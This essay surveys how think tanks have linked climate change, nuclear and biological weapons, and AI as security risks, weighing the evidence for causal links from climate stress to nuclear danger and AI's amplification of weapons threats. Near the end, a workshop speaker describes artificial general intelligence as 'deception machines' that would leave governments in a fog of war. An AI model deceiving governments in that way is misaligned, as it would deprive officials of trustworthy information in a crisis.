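# Treating climate change, strategic weapons and AI as linked security risks

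## How climate change, strategic weapons and AI came onto the security agenda

Governments took up climate change, strategic weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) as separate problems, decades apart, and mostly different specialists worked on each. Strategic weapons are those whose use could decide a war or devastate a society, chiefly nuclear and biological weapons. Climate security is the study of how climate change affects conflict, armed forces and the stability of states. AI risk means harm from the misuse or failure of AI, or from people losing control of it. Since the late 2010s, a few policy institutes, most of them in Washington, have argued that officials should look at some or all of these dangers together. They call the subject "convergence", meaning that the risks meet and affect one another. Other specialists doubt the connections, or fear that combining the subjects would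 harm the work on each.

### What security think tanks do

A think tank is an organisation, usually a nonprofit, that produces research for policymakers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded at Georgetown University in 1962, is a large and fairly typical example. CSIS describes its purpose as defining "the future of national security", but most of its daily work is more modest. When the Pentagon released a new National Defense Strategy in January 2026, for instance, CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* compared the document's length with that of earlier strategies, charted how much text went to each issue, counted 47 references to the president and listed the topics that had been dropped, including climate change.

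Smaller institutes often do as much training and organizing of meetings as writing. The Center for Climate and Security's *About* page lists research, private meetings with policymakers, fellowships, professional networks and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis.

Governments, foundations and campaigns pay for this research, often project by project, which gives funders some say over what gets studied, if not over the conclusions. Sustainable Security's *National Security And The Threat of Climate Change* describes CNA, the institute behind the best-known climate security report, as a think tank funded by the US Defense Department. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, is a recurring funder of work on AI. Its head of AI and national security leads grantmaking on AI's effects on weapons of mass destruction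 and on nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, computers and communications that detect a nuclear attack and carry orders), according to its *Hamza Chaudhry* profile. It also supports an Institute for Security and Technology project on how national security officials perceive the risks of advanced AI, according to *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*.

Most readers of this work are officials. The *Project summary* of a series on climate risk in five countries and regions, including North Korea, mentions briefings for congressional staff of both parties and for defence, diplomatic and development officials. People also move between government and the think tanks that publish this work. According to the *Mallory Stewart* page of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Stewart ran the State Department's arms control bureau from 2022 to 2025 and now heads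 a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks.

### How each risk entered security policy

The people who built the atomic bomb were among the first to organise politically around it. In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which they renamed the Federation of American Scientists a year later. According to the federation, its founders wanted a law that would put atomic energy under civilian control and promote international cooperation, and wanted to teach the public about the weapon's implications. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, places the group in a wider movement that included the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the journal that later created the Doomsday Clock.

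The Federation of American Scientists won much of what it wanted at home, but international control never came about. By 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members, and its *Our History* page credits it with a large role in passing the McMahon Act, which kept the nuclear arsenal in civilian rather than military hands. It stayed poor for decades, and in 1969 it had a budget of roughly $7,000 and ran mostly on volunteers. But it had set a pattern in which technical experts tell officials that their subject has become a matter of national survival.

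Retired officers supplied that authority for climate change. Researchers had been writing about "environmental security" for some time when CNA (2007) published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*. CNA had convened a Military Advisory Board of eleven retired admirals and generals, with Sherri Goodman as its executive director. It asked them how climate change might affect American security over the next 30 to 40 years, about the time it takes to develop a new military capability.

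The board's central finding was that climate change acts as a "threat multiplier", making existing dangers worse without being their main cause. It reasoned that food production would fall, clean water would become scarcer, disease would spread and people would move in search of resources. In states that were already fragile, these demands would exceed the government's capacity, leaving room for internal conflict, extremism and authoritarian rule. The United States might then be drawn in, either to stabilise a country before it collapsed or to rebuild it afterwards. For many Asian, African and Middle Eastern nations, CNA expected "widespread political instability and the likelihood of failed states".

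That is a strong forecast, and it came from expert judgement. The officers heard from intelligence officials, business leaders and climate scientists, travelled to Britain for more meetings, and drew on their knowledge of regions where they had served. General Gordon Sullivan, the board's chairman and a former Army chief of staff, defended acting on such evidence by comparing climate change with the Cold War. The United States had spent billions to prevent a Soviet missile attack, a low-probability, high-consequence event. Climate change without action seemed to him to be both high-probability and high-consequence. "We never have 100 percent certainty," he said. His comparison is a decent argument for preparing under uncertainty, but it provides no estimate of how much conflict climate change will cause.

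The board recommended including climate change in national security and defence strategies and in intelligence estimates. It also asked for long-term targets for cutting greenhouse gases, help for poorer countries to cope with the effects, lower fuel use by the armed forces, and a survey of how storms and rising seas would affect military bases.

The phrase "threat multiplier" spread much further than the report's recommendations. Goodman and Baudu (2023), in *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"*, trace its use in US legislation, foreign governments' policies and academic writing. Goodman led the group that coined the term, so the paper is partly a history of her own success, though she and Baudu acknowledge that the term is debated. Seven years after the report, she was still presenting the board's work, testifying to the Senate Budget Committee on behalf of its members, by then sixteen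 admirals and generals (Goodman, 2014, *The Cost of Inaction*).

For more than a decade, including under the first Trump administration, US intelligence agencies covered climate change in their annual threat assessment to Congress. In 2019 they expected climate change to fuel competition for resources, economic distress and social discontent. They dropped the subject in March 2025, as Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) reported. The 2026 edition left it out again, apart from a sentence on extreme weather as an indirect driver of migration. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, points out that the assessment has a whole section on the Arctic, which it describes as more "accessible" without explaining why. Sikorsky directs the Center for Climate and Security and so has an interest in the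 matter, but readers can check the omission in the assessment itself. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 mentions climate change briefly, to dismiss it, as Waldman (2025) reported in *White House says the real threat is climate policy*. By contrast, Germany published an intelligence assessment of climate risk in 2024, and Britain released one on nature, biodiversity and security in early 2026.

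AI has become more prominent in the same documents while climate change has dropped out of them. AI was at first a matter for technology and industrial policy. Congress then set up a three-year National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its job, according to AI Today (2025), was to assess AI's strategic implications and draw up a national plan. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, now calls AI policy "a central issue for U.S. national security" in *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*. By June 2025 security specialists were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of disciplines. In a talk that month, which SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*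 (2025) summarises, Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation compared AGI to a team of geniuses working in tandem.

The March 2026 threat assessment, which omits climate change, calls AI a "defining technology", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, notes that it lists AI and quantum computing as technological challenges, in a document that also covers drug cartels, migration and terrorism. Two months later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) described AI as "no longer a standalone technology policy issue", because people are building it into biological research, cyber operations and military decision-making, and it now bears on nuclear stability.

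### The Council on Strategic Risks

In 2010, three years after the CNA report, Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell founded the Center for Climate and Security, a small institute that has since worked on all three subjects. It took up nuclear questions over the next few years, and in November 2017 a working group it chaired published a framework for studying climate change, nuclear issues and security together. UNC Greensboro (2017), where one member of the group taught, announced the framework as the first of its kind and said its premise was that officials need to understand "how these issues influence one another".

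The Council on Strategic Risks, which dates from the same year, became the Center's parent organisation and brought together people from two older fields. Janne Nolan, a scholar of nuclear strategy who had worked in the State Department and the Senate, played a major part in founding it, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *A Tribute to Dr. Janne E. Nolan* (2019). She had also founded and for many years chaired the Nuclear Security Working Group, a non-partisan network that inspired much of the Council's work. Goodman, from the CNA board, was chair of the Council's board by 2019.

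The Council had three parts from early on: the existing climate centre, a Center on Strategic Weapons, and the Converging Risks Lab, which was meant to bring the other two together. According to a mission statement on PreventionWeb, a disaster-reduction site, the founders set up the Lab to assemble experts from the Council's separate institutes and elsewhere in the security world to ask forward-looking questions about risks that cross sectors. In money terms, the Council was at first mainly a climate organisation. *The Council on Strategic Risks*, a profile by Impala that draws on the Council's tax filing, lists about $241,600 for the climate centre and $19,700 for the weapons centre in 2018.

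Nolan died in 2019, and the weapons centre took her name. In January 2020 the founders handed the Council to Christine Parthemore. She had advised the Pentagon's office for nuclear, chemical and biological defence and, before that, had worked on one of the first think-tank programmes on climate and security, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* (2020). In October 2020 the Council published *The Council on Strategic Risks Offers Recommendations for the Next U.S. Administration*, a single set of proposals covering biological, climate and nuclear threats.

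The Lab has changed its subject several times since then. It took on ecological security, which concerns how damage to nature affects the stability of states. The Natural Security Campaign made the Lab's report on the subject possible, according to WCS's *Top Security Experts Identify Ecological Disruption as a Major Security Threat*. According to staff announcements by the Center for Climate and Security, the Lab's deputy director, Andrea Rezzonico, later moved to the climate centre to lead its ecological security programme, while the Lab hired a foresight specialist to study the long-term consequences of nuclear weapons use.

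AI came next, in 2025, when the Lab and the Future of Life Institute started the "AGI and National Security Convergence Project". Its main activity was a fellowship from November 2025 to July 2026 for American citizens with ten or more years' experience. *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, on the job site MyCVCreator, reproduces the call for applications. Fellows were to take a six-meeting course, play through two scenarios about AI in the military, and finish with a day of games on how a crisis involving superintelligence might escalate. The organisers wanted people with backgrounds in fields such as arms control, verification, diplomacy and counterterrorism. The call does not mention climate change.

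The Council works on all three risks, but mostly two at a time. It has paired climate change with nuclear weapons since 2017 and, more recently, AI with military affairs. It has done less on AI and climate. The Center for Climate and Security has held an online event on what AI means for climate security, which covered AI's water and energy use and its possible help in preparing for disasters. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, people from the Council appeared on separate panels on space, nuclear proliferation and climate.

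### What "linked" can mean

The Council describes its field as risks that "intersect and exacerbate one another", which is a claim about cause and effect. People who call risks linked often mean something weaker, and the 2007 CNA report contains three different versions of the idea.

One risk is causally linked to another when it changes the other's likelihood or severity. The officers claimed this kind of link when they described a chain from failing harvests to failing states. Their claim depends on evidence that conflict becomes more likely or more severe when the climate deteriorates and other conditions stay the same.

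A common response is to adopt one measure that reduces several risks, whether or not those risks affect one another. The officers liked energy efficiency because it would cut both carbon emissions and the country's dependence on foreign oil. "Because the issues are linked," they wrote, "solutions to one affect the other." The test of such a measure is whether it works for both purposes, and whether two separate measures would have done better for the same money.

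An even looser way to link risks is to put them on a common list and assess them side by side because of their scale, without claiming that one affects another. Sullivan did this in a small way by comparing the probability and consequences of climate change with those of a Soviet missile attack. This approach requires only an estimate of each risk, though good estimates are hard to get.

Problems arise when support for one meaning of "linked" is treated as support for another. Better early warning could help with both epidemics and famines even if neither makes the other more likely. A causal link also does not guarantee that two risks call for a common response. If drought did make war between two nuclear powers more likely, the best remedy might still be an ordinary arms control treaty.

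Lists that group these risks usually use two further terms, global catastrophic risk and existential risk. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Existential risk, in US law, is the potential for human extinction. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left survivors would be a global catastrophe without causing extinction. Some philosophers also count as existential any outcome in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its prospects. Security writers can use the term more loosely still. In a 2020 release from the Center for Climate and Security, the Council called both nuclear dangers and climate change "major existential risks to society". Under the legal definition, that would mean both could cause human extinction, which is probably a far stronger claim than the writers intended.

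There are four competing views on how to treat these risks. The Council on Strategic Risks is the main proponent of the view that climate change and nuclear dangers worsen each other and need to be studied together. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute focus on AI instead because they think it can amplify the dangers of nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber technologies, an argument set out in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence*. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk would put all the largest dangers on one list, whether or not they are connected. Some scholars and officials would keep the risks separate, either because they find the causal evidence weak or because they object to securitisation, the practice of presenting an issue as an urgent threat to justify exceptional measures.

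## The view that climate and nuclear risks worsen each other

The Council on Strategic Risks makes its case about climate and nuclear dangers mainly through the Center for Climate and Security, whose working group set it out in 2017. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank that works mainly on nuclear weapons, has since published a broader version of the argument. Both claim a causal link, the hardest kind to establish, so it matters how they reached that conclusion.

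### The 2017 working group

In May 2017 the Center, with money from the MacArthur Foundation, gathered a Working Group on Climate, Nuclear, and Security Affairs for two days at a conference centre in Virginia. Six months later Parthemore and Nolan (2017) summarised what its members had said in *A Framework for Understanding and Managing the Intersection of Climate Change*. The paper lists 24 people, including retired generals and admirals, former officials, academics, journalists and the head of a nuclear fuel company. Eight sat on the Center's own advisory board. The organisers deliberately invited people who disagreed about nuclear power and the likelihood of nuclear war. But all of them had agreed to join a project whose stated purpose was to explore how the risks combine.

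The group began with a thought experiment, which led to a long discussion of what might trigger a nuclear war, and members drew on their own careers for examples. Parthemore and Nolan acknowledge that specialists in one field may have misjudged the facts of another, and that the text does not represent a consensus. Yet near the end they write that the framework "proved" a premise of the project, that climate, nuclear and security events are combining in discernible patterns. A workshop can't prove that. Two dozen experts asked to look for connections will list some, and somebody then has to check the list against places where the same conditions were present and nothing happened.

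The group picked out two "breaking points" that the world must avoid, nuclear war and catastrophic climate change, and sorted the connections into five categories.

| Category | What the group had in mind | An example it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Security trends | Civilian nuclear programmes can alarm neighbours or attract terrorists, even when governments start them for climate reasons | India's pledge under the Paris climate agreement mentioned fast breeder reactors, which can produce weapons-usable material, and Pakistani media voiced alarm |
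| Political, social and economic disruption | Protest, migration and food shortages limit what governments can do | Local resistance to nuclear power in Japan and parts of India |
| Governance | Treaties and international bodies steady the system when they are strong | India cites climate change in its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets export rules, although it remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
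| Science, technology, talent and markets | The countries that sell reactors and collect climate data influence how safely others use nuclear power | Russia's growing dominance of reactor exports |
| Conflict regions | All of these pressures meet in particular places | South Asia |

These categories are broad enough to include almost anything, and the group also discussed religion, social media, 3D printing and the US Navy's difficulty in recruiting nuclear specialists.

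Parthemore and Nolan's first examples are Bangladesh, Jordan and Nigeria. Bangladesh was building reactors with Russian help while coping with rising seas, changing meltwater from Himalayan glaciers, terrorism and overpopulation. Jordan wanted nuclear power partly to run desalination plants, because refugees and a changing climate had worsened its water shortage, but the plan met opposition at home. Nigeria was moving slowly towards a nuclear programme during a drought and the Boko Haram insurgency, and its energy infrastructure had a long history of attacks.

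None of the three has nuclear weapons. The group worried about sabotage there, poorly guarded nuclear material, or a government too overwhelmed to manage an accident. Those dangers are real, but they are very different from nuclear war. The report uses "nuclear" for both power stations and warheads, so a reader can easily mistake evidence about power stations for evidence about warheads. Jordan's case also partly counts against the view, since a well-run reactor that desalinated seawater would relieve the water shortage.

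The four priority regions are just as mixed. The group had good reason to rank South Asia highest. It counted three nuclear-armed states in the wider region, Indian and Pakistani forces were regularly firing at each other, and the countries share rivers that depend on shrinking glaciers. In the Middle East, the group saw drought and extreme heat alongside fears about nuclear latency, a country's ability to turn a civilian programme into a weapons programme at short notice. Around the South China Sea, it pointed to territorial disputes, declining fisheries and Chinese plans for floating reactors. Central and North Africa had only a few research reactors, and made the list because of migration, drought, terrorism, weak government and several countries' nuclear ambitions. Parthemore and Nolan concede that in some of these places the link may be "geographic correlation and not necessarily causation".

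### From climate stress to nuclear danger

The Center's case can be pieced together from the 2017 report and its sequels, though the Center never sets it out as a formal argument. The first premise is that warming will change the physical environment. If the world warms by 2°C, Parthemore and Nolan expect seas to rise by about 20 centimetres by mid-century and 50 by 2100, with more frequent and more intense droughts in the Middle East and alternating floods and dry spells below the Himalayas. This premise rests on climate science and is the best supported in the argument.

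On this view, failed harvests, displaced people and power cuts also weaken states that were already struggling, as the CNA officers had argued ten years earlier. Parthemore and Nolan cite a 2012 US intelligence assessment that water problems would bring instability within a decade, and call the Syrian drought's contribution to the civil war a clear example. The assessment was itself a judgement, and researchers dispute how much the drought mattered in Syria.

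The group reasoned that weakened governments handle nuclear dangers badly, and that this could happen in three ways. An overstretched state might fail to protect a reactor in an emergency. A state that feels threatened might start to want nuclear weapons, or give its neighbours reason to suspect that it does. Two nuclear-armed states might let a dispute over water or territory escalate, more through misperception than intent. Only the third leads directly to nuclear war, and India and Pakistan are the obvious example. Penrose (2024), in *De-siloing Existential Threats II*, a report from BASIC, points out that the Indus flows through India before it reaches Pakistan, that Pakistan relies heavily on it for irrigation, and that India has built dams despite Pakistan's objections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects severe water shortages in the basin by 2050.

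In its report on the 2017 workshop, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cited a 2011 Pakistani newspaper editorial. The editorial urged Pakistan to tell India that a war over water was possible and that "this time the war will be a nuclear one". This is evidence that influential people in the region have themselves linked water disputes to nuclear war, but it does not show that a government has planned for one. The claim that water stress could lead to nuclear use still rests on expert judgement.

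The last premise is that the institutions that might contain these risks are weakening too. The Working Group met again in January 2018, and Center for Climate and Security's *A clear path for reducing complex threats* lists the questions the group discussed: what tools governments could use, how to make dangerous combinations less likely in the priority regions, and how to explain such risks to the public. Two of the contributors, John Conger and Shiloh Fetzek, observed that one set of international regimes deals with nuclear safety and proliferation and another with climate, "but they don't interact". Planetary Security Initiative's *How climate change reinforces nuclear threats* quotes their remark and adds that the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk, could have examined what natural disasters would mean around nuclear facilities but did not do so explicitly.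 This criticism is fair and easy to check, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the gap in planning is.

Parthemore and Nolan's conclusion is more cautious than their framework might suggest. They write that "some in the group" had a general sense that a hotter world would probably be closer to conflicts that could escalate into nuclear war, "even if the exact chains of events and causal mechanisms are not well understood". They support this with a 2007 scenario by Leon Fuerth, a former official who was also a member of the group, in which temperatures rise to 2.6°C above 1990 levels within 30 years. Fuerth concluded that one could not exclude nuclear war as a political consequence, a claim so weak that few people would dispute it. *Environment of Peace* describes worsening security and environmental decline as two layers of risk that interact to produce a third, and likewise says that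 humanity is "only beginning to grasp" the significance of that third layer.

A shorter version of the argument leaves out weak states. Fires, floods and rising seas can damage nuclear weapons facilities even in the richest countries. In 2024 a wildfire in Texas forced the evacuation of Pantex, the main American plant for assembling and dismantling warheads, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, which also describes possible effects on submarines, missile silos and bomber bases. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Climate–Nuclear Weapons Nexus* programme studies these effects and says officials and experts have paid them little attention. This is the best-documented link in the field, and it shows that climate change can disrupt an arsenal. It is less clear whether the disruption would make nuclear war more likely, since a country that doubts its own forces might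 become more nervous or more cautious.

The group's second round of papers also moved it closer to policy. In the announcement, *Amidst Growing Nuclear and Climate Threats, A New Series of Reports* (Center for Climate and Security, 2018), Parthemore recommended war games and scenario exercises on countries such as Iran, Pakistan and Russia. She also mentioned AI, but as a tool to help experts see how the trends combine. In March 2019, according to the Center for Climate and Security, the group published a paper on "nuclear weapon capable states", which focused more closely on the countries where the group's central fear could come true.

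### The duty to prepare

Many steps in this chain of reasoning are uncertain. In *The Responsibility to Prepare and Prevent*, Werrell and Femia offer a reason for governments to act despite such uncertainty, for climate security as a whole. The name echoes the Responsibility to Protect, the principle UN members endorsed in 2005 that states must protect people from genocide and other mass atrocities.

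Werrell and Femia argue that climate change brings unprecedented risks, and that technology, mainly climate models, gives people an unprecedented ability to foresee them. Together, they argue, these create a responsibility to act early. The argument relies on a moral premise that most people would accept, that anyone who can foresee serious harm and can reduce it ought to try. By that standard, a modern government that did nothing despite thirty years' warning of a drought is negligent in a way that a medieval king, who had no such warning, was not.

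The claim about foresight is the argument's weak point. Climate models can project temperatures and sea levels decades ahead, but they can't project wars, and Parthemore and Nolan write that predictive capabilities are "normally low in conflict studies and nuclear affairs". Werrell and Femia themselves complain that climate security lacks accepted projections and consists mostly of "forensic analysis", which explains crises after they happen. So their principle works well for a reactor on a low-lying coast, where engineers can estimate how high the water will come, but less well for a nuclear war that begins with a drought, because nobody can say which drought it would be or how likely the war is.

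Werrell and Femia would presumably reply that poor foresight is a reason to improve it. Their main proposals aim to do this through new international bodies that would assess climate security risks and coordinate the response. The reply seems right, but it supports only a duty to find out more, which is much weaker than a duty to act on what the Working Group suspects.

### BASIC and the case against silos

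BASIC's version comes from its Emerging Voices Network, which recruits early-career specialists, many from countries and communities that nuclear policymakers rarely hear from. With funding from Ploughshares, the network has produced a series called "De-siloing Existential Threats". A silo here is a field whose members talk mainly to one another. Participants met in focus groups, imagined 2045 or a world without nuclear deterrence, and worked backward from those futures to recommendations. Penrose, who wrote up the second and third rounds, notes that the results do not reflect BASIC's views.

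Penrose argues that nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, biotechnology and AI are "inextricably linked", so studying any one of them alone leaves serious gaps in understanding and policy. There is decent evidence that people do study them alone. *Existential silos* (2025) reviewed policy documents and scholarship on nuclear and environmental futures from 1990 to 2024, and found that writers generally treated the two as different types of threat and ignored how they might interact. Kosal (2025) calls the effects of new climate-driven nuclear power on non-proliferation "largely unexplored". Neither finding shows how large the interactions are, because scholars would also have good reason to study climate change and nuclear weapons separately if the two barely affected each other.

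The network's definition of "existential" causes more trouble. It covers literal threats to humanity's existence but also, in Penrose's words, "threats to our way of life and place in the natural world". One advantage is that climate change plainly qualifies without anyone having to argue that it could kill everyone. But the broad definition also makes links between existential threats much easier to find. One focus group cited the reported hacking of Sellafield, Britain's most hazardous nuclear site, as a case that combines nuclear security, the environment and emerging technology. A successful attack there could poison a region, which would count as existential under this definition even though it would not come close to ending humanity.

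Penrose defines "existential" broadly but later describes the same dangers as issues that "could threaten our very existence". This shift in meaning may lead readers to believe that several routes to extinction reinforce one another, when the examples mostly show that several serious problems do. The links are quite easy to defend under the broad meaning, but "existential" then loses some of its urgency.

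The series explains in detail how nuclear war could worsen climate risks, which the Center's work mostly does not. Penrose (2025), in *De-siloing Existential Threats III*, describes how one focus group borrowed the risk researcher Seth Baum's idea of a "double catastrophe", in which one disaster or its consequences sets off or worsens another. In a world already struggling with climate change, a regional nuclear war could throw enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. A climate disaster could also raise nuclear risks by damaging infrastructure, heightening regional tensions or speeding up the spread of weapons. The group concluded that each threat can be a "risk multiplier" for the other.

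The claim that nuclear war would disrupt the climate has very different support from the claim that climate disaster could lead to nuclear war. Researchers study nuclear winter with climate models, and they can debate the amount of smoke and how long it would last. Whether climate disaster leads to nuclear war depends on what governments decide, and on this question the focus group had only the same kind of judgement that the Working Group had used in Virginia.

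The group's own scenarios show how hard it is to make climate change a main cause of nuclear danger. In one, China invades Taiwan by 2030, a war with the United States follows, and a military miscalculation leads to nuclear use. Climate change has nothing to do with how the war begins. In the other, the two countries remain in a long cold war while energy companies use climate conferences to promote small modular reactors (compact power plants built largely in factories). The reactors spread around the world, and so do accidents, terrorist attacks and secret weapons programmes. In this scenario, the danger comes from how people respond to climate change. That may be the more plausible connection of the two, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to cut emissions quickly with nuclear power.

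### How much a link could matter

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has provided more careful terms for such arguments. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord distinguishes the dangers that could themselves cause such a catastrophe from "existential risk factors", which make those dangers more likely or harder to survive. His leading example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Humanity would survive most such wars, but any of them could lead to nuclear war or a reckless race to build new weapons.

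To measure a risk factor, you compare the total risk as things stand with the total risk if the factor were absent or as small as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10 per cent in a world with a stable climate and 11 per cent in the actual world. Climate change would then add one percentage point to the risk. That increase would matter a great deal because of the harm a nuclear war would do, even though climate change would not be the main cause of nuclear war and historians might hardly mention it when explaining any particular one.

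This is probably the best way to state the Center's case. It doesn't assume that climate change could kill everyone or that every drought ends in a crisis, and it fits the old description of climate change as a threat multiplier. It also makes clear that the case needs estimates of both numbers, and Parthemore and Nolan offer neither.

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism for "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become causally entangled and leave humanity markedly worse off. In this account, a crisis needs both slow-moving stresses, such as warming or growing inequality, that weaken a system over years, and a sudden trigger that pushes it out of its stable state. This helps to explain why the same event can pass almost unnoticed in one decade and cause havoc in another. In South Asia, for example, shrinking glaciers and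 a growing population would be stresses, and a terrorist attack in Kashmir could be the trigger.

Lawrence and colleagues then describe three ways in which crises can connect. In the simplest, two systems share a common stress, such as a heatwave that withers crops and shuts down power stations. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system sets off one in another. In a feedback, each crisis makes the other worse, as in BASIC's double catastrophe. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) turns this into a practical method that uses diagrams to trace stresses, triggers and crises across systems and over time.

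These distinctions matter for the Working Group's list because much of it describes common stresses, and only dominoes and feedbacks support the claim that climate and nuclear risks worsen each other. Drought in Nigeria, for example, may make it harder both to feed people and to run a safe nuclear programme, but that doesn't mean hunger causes nuclear accidents or the other way round.

### Is everything connected to everything?

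Sceptics can object that, with enough effort, any two problems in a complicated world can be connected, so a connection between climate change and nuclear weapons tells us nothing special about them. Polycrisis theorists have often heard this objection. Homer-Dixon, writing with Lawrence and Scott Janzwood, acknowledged a backlash against the word "polycrisis" but replied that the idea can prompt serious research into how crises interact. In *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene*, Lawrence partly agrees with the critics and says that haphazard use of the term hinders knowledge.

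The best reply to the objection is to accept it. Connections differ enormously in strength, and a useful theory should help rule most of them out. Anyone who claims a link should be able to name the stress, the trigger, the systems involved and how trouble passes between them. Several of the Working Group's links fail this test. The American national laboratories work on both climate and nuclear science, and religious groups campaign on both subjects, but neither fact makes either danger worse. The same is true of the shared history, scientists and tools that Parthemore describes in *Nuclear-climate connections*, although the chapter also argues that the two risks are now meeting in social and political ways.

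The Indus case meets this standard because it has a measurable stress, two hostile nuclear-armed states that both depend on the water, and a long record of armed clashes that could act as triggers. Damage to weapons plants and bases also meets it, though the stakes are smaller. By this standard, the Center and BASIC have a few strong candidates for a causal link and many weak ones, and they would probably persuade more people if they dropped the weak ones.

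Proponents of this view would also do well to say what evidence would change their minds. In *Stability at Stake* (CNAS, 2018), one of its follow-up papers, the Working Group held that there are "no linear, predictable pathways" to catastrophe. That may well be true of complex systems, but it means almost no evidence could count against the theory, because a peaceful decade fits it as well as a violent one. A more testable version would predict, for instance, that crises between India and Pakistan become more frequent or more severe in years when the rivers run low.

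## The view that AI makes weapons risks worse

In the climate argument, climate change affects nuclear risk indirectly, through harvests, migration and weak governments. People who put AI at the centre argue for a more direct link. Scientists, hackers and soldiers already use AI, so improvements in it may directly change how much harm they can do. Three American organisations make this causal argument in somewhat different ways: the Future of Life Institute, the Federation of American Scientists and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Their work on it leaves out climate change.

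### Two kinds of convergence

Dual-use technologies can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The Future of Life Institute holds that AI, itself dual-use, amplifies the dual use of other technologies and is "uniquely capable" of being built into them. On this view, policymakers who study each technology alone wrongly assume that the technologies barely affect one another. The institute proposes sorting the resulting dangers into two kinds: convergence by technology and convergence by security environment.

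The institute doesn't define either kind of convergence or say which of its examples belong where, but the names suggest a reasonable reading. In convergence by technology, AI becomes part of making or using some other weapon. The institute's clearest example is that AI systems can generate thousands of new toxic compounds, and most of those compounds and their key ingredients were on no government watch-list. Watch-lists name known substances, so a tool that proposes unknown ones undermines them. But somebody still has to make the compound, check that it works and deliver it, and the institute skips over those steps when it calls the designs "novel chemical weapons".

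In convergence by security environment, AI changes the conditions in which states hold weapons, even if the weapons stay the same. For example, if AI became very good at finding missile launchers and submarines in satellite images and sensor data, their owner could no longer be confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Deterrence depends on that confidence, and without it the owner might be tempted to fire early in a crisis. The institute includes this loss of deterrent value among its nuclear concerns, along with AI-generated disinformation that drives a crisis towards war.

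The two kinds of link need different evidence. Researchers can test much of the first by experiment, giving people a task with and without AI and comparing the results. The second depends on what rival governments believe about each other. The Federation of American Scientists points out that in a crisis, beliefs about an adversary's AI may matter more than how well it works, because outsiders can hardly inspect it. A government that overrates its rival's AI could panic over an ability that doesn't exist. So a finding that AI performs badly at some military task would weaken the case for the first kind of link but might not affect the case for the second.

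### Speed and private control

Nuclear security has always depended on technology, including the hydrogen bomb, satellite photography and missile submarines, but NTI's *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security* gives two reasons to treat AI as a special case. Each generation of AI arrives quickly and helps to speed up the next, and companies make many of the important decisions. A firm could release a model as a commercial programming tool and unintentionally change what a hostile state can do to a military network. NTI argues elsewhere that the existing system of deterrence, arms control and oversight was built for fewer actors and slower change.

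NTI interviewed 30 experts about how AI might help prevent nuclear use as well as how it might cause it. The Future of Life Institute's argument has a gap here. If AI amplifies both the good and the bad uses of a technology, the total danger rises only where attackers gain more than defenders, or where speed itself does damage. One would have to show that separately for biology, computer networks and nuclear forces.

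Security specialists may also agree that AI is converging with other technologies partly because they have read the same documents. For *Securing converged technologies*, two British researchers, Dwyer and Brough, held 16 interviews and a workshop to find out which combinations of technologies might affect cyber security. Their experts found the task hard and often relied on well-known technologies and existing strategy documents.

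### The workshops behind *Converging Risks*

*Converging Risks* gives the fullest version of the AI-centred view. The Federation of American Scientists published it in May 2026, at the end of an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute, its partner and funder. The project began from a complaint, much like BASIC's, that experts were working in silos. Nuclear experts studied command systems, biosecurity experts studied pathogen design and AI researchers argued about the pace of progress, but they had no common language. The Federation's *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) set the scope as nuclear and biological weapons, cyber warfare, lethal autonomy "and other areas".

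The organisers held six roundtables. Four covered nuclear command and control, biosecurity, cyber operations and military integration (the use of AI in ordinary military work and decisions). The fifth covered artificial general intelligence, and the sixth was an attempt to connect the other five. More than 300 people took part in the project's events.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes one such meeting, held at the US Capitol in September 2025 and attended by about 80 people, including two members of Congress. They couldn't agree on what artificial general intelligence was. One speaker described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third as a system that could automate AI research. Their forecasts of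 when it would arrive also varied widely. Yet they broadly agreed that the government should begin with preparations that would be useful whatever happened.

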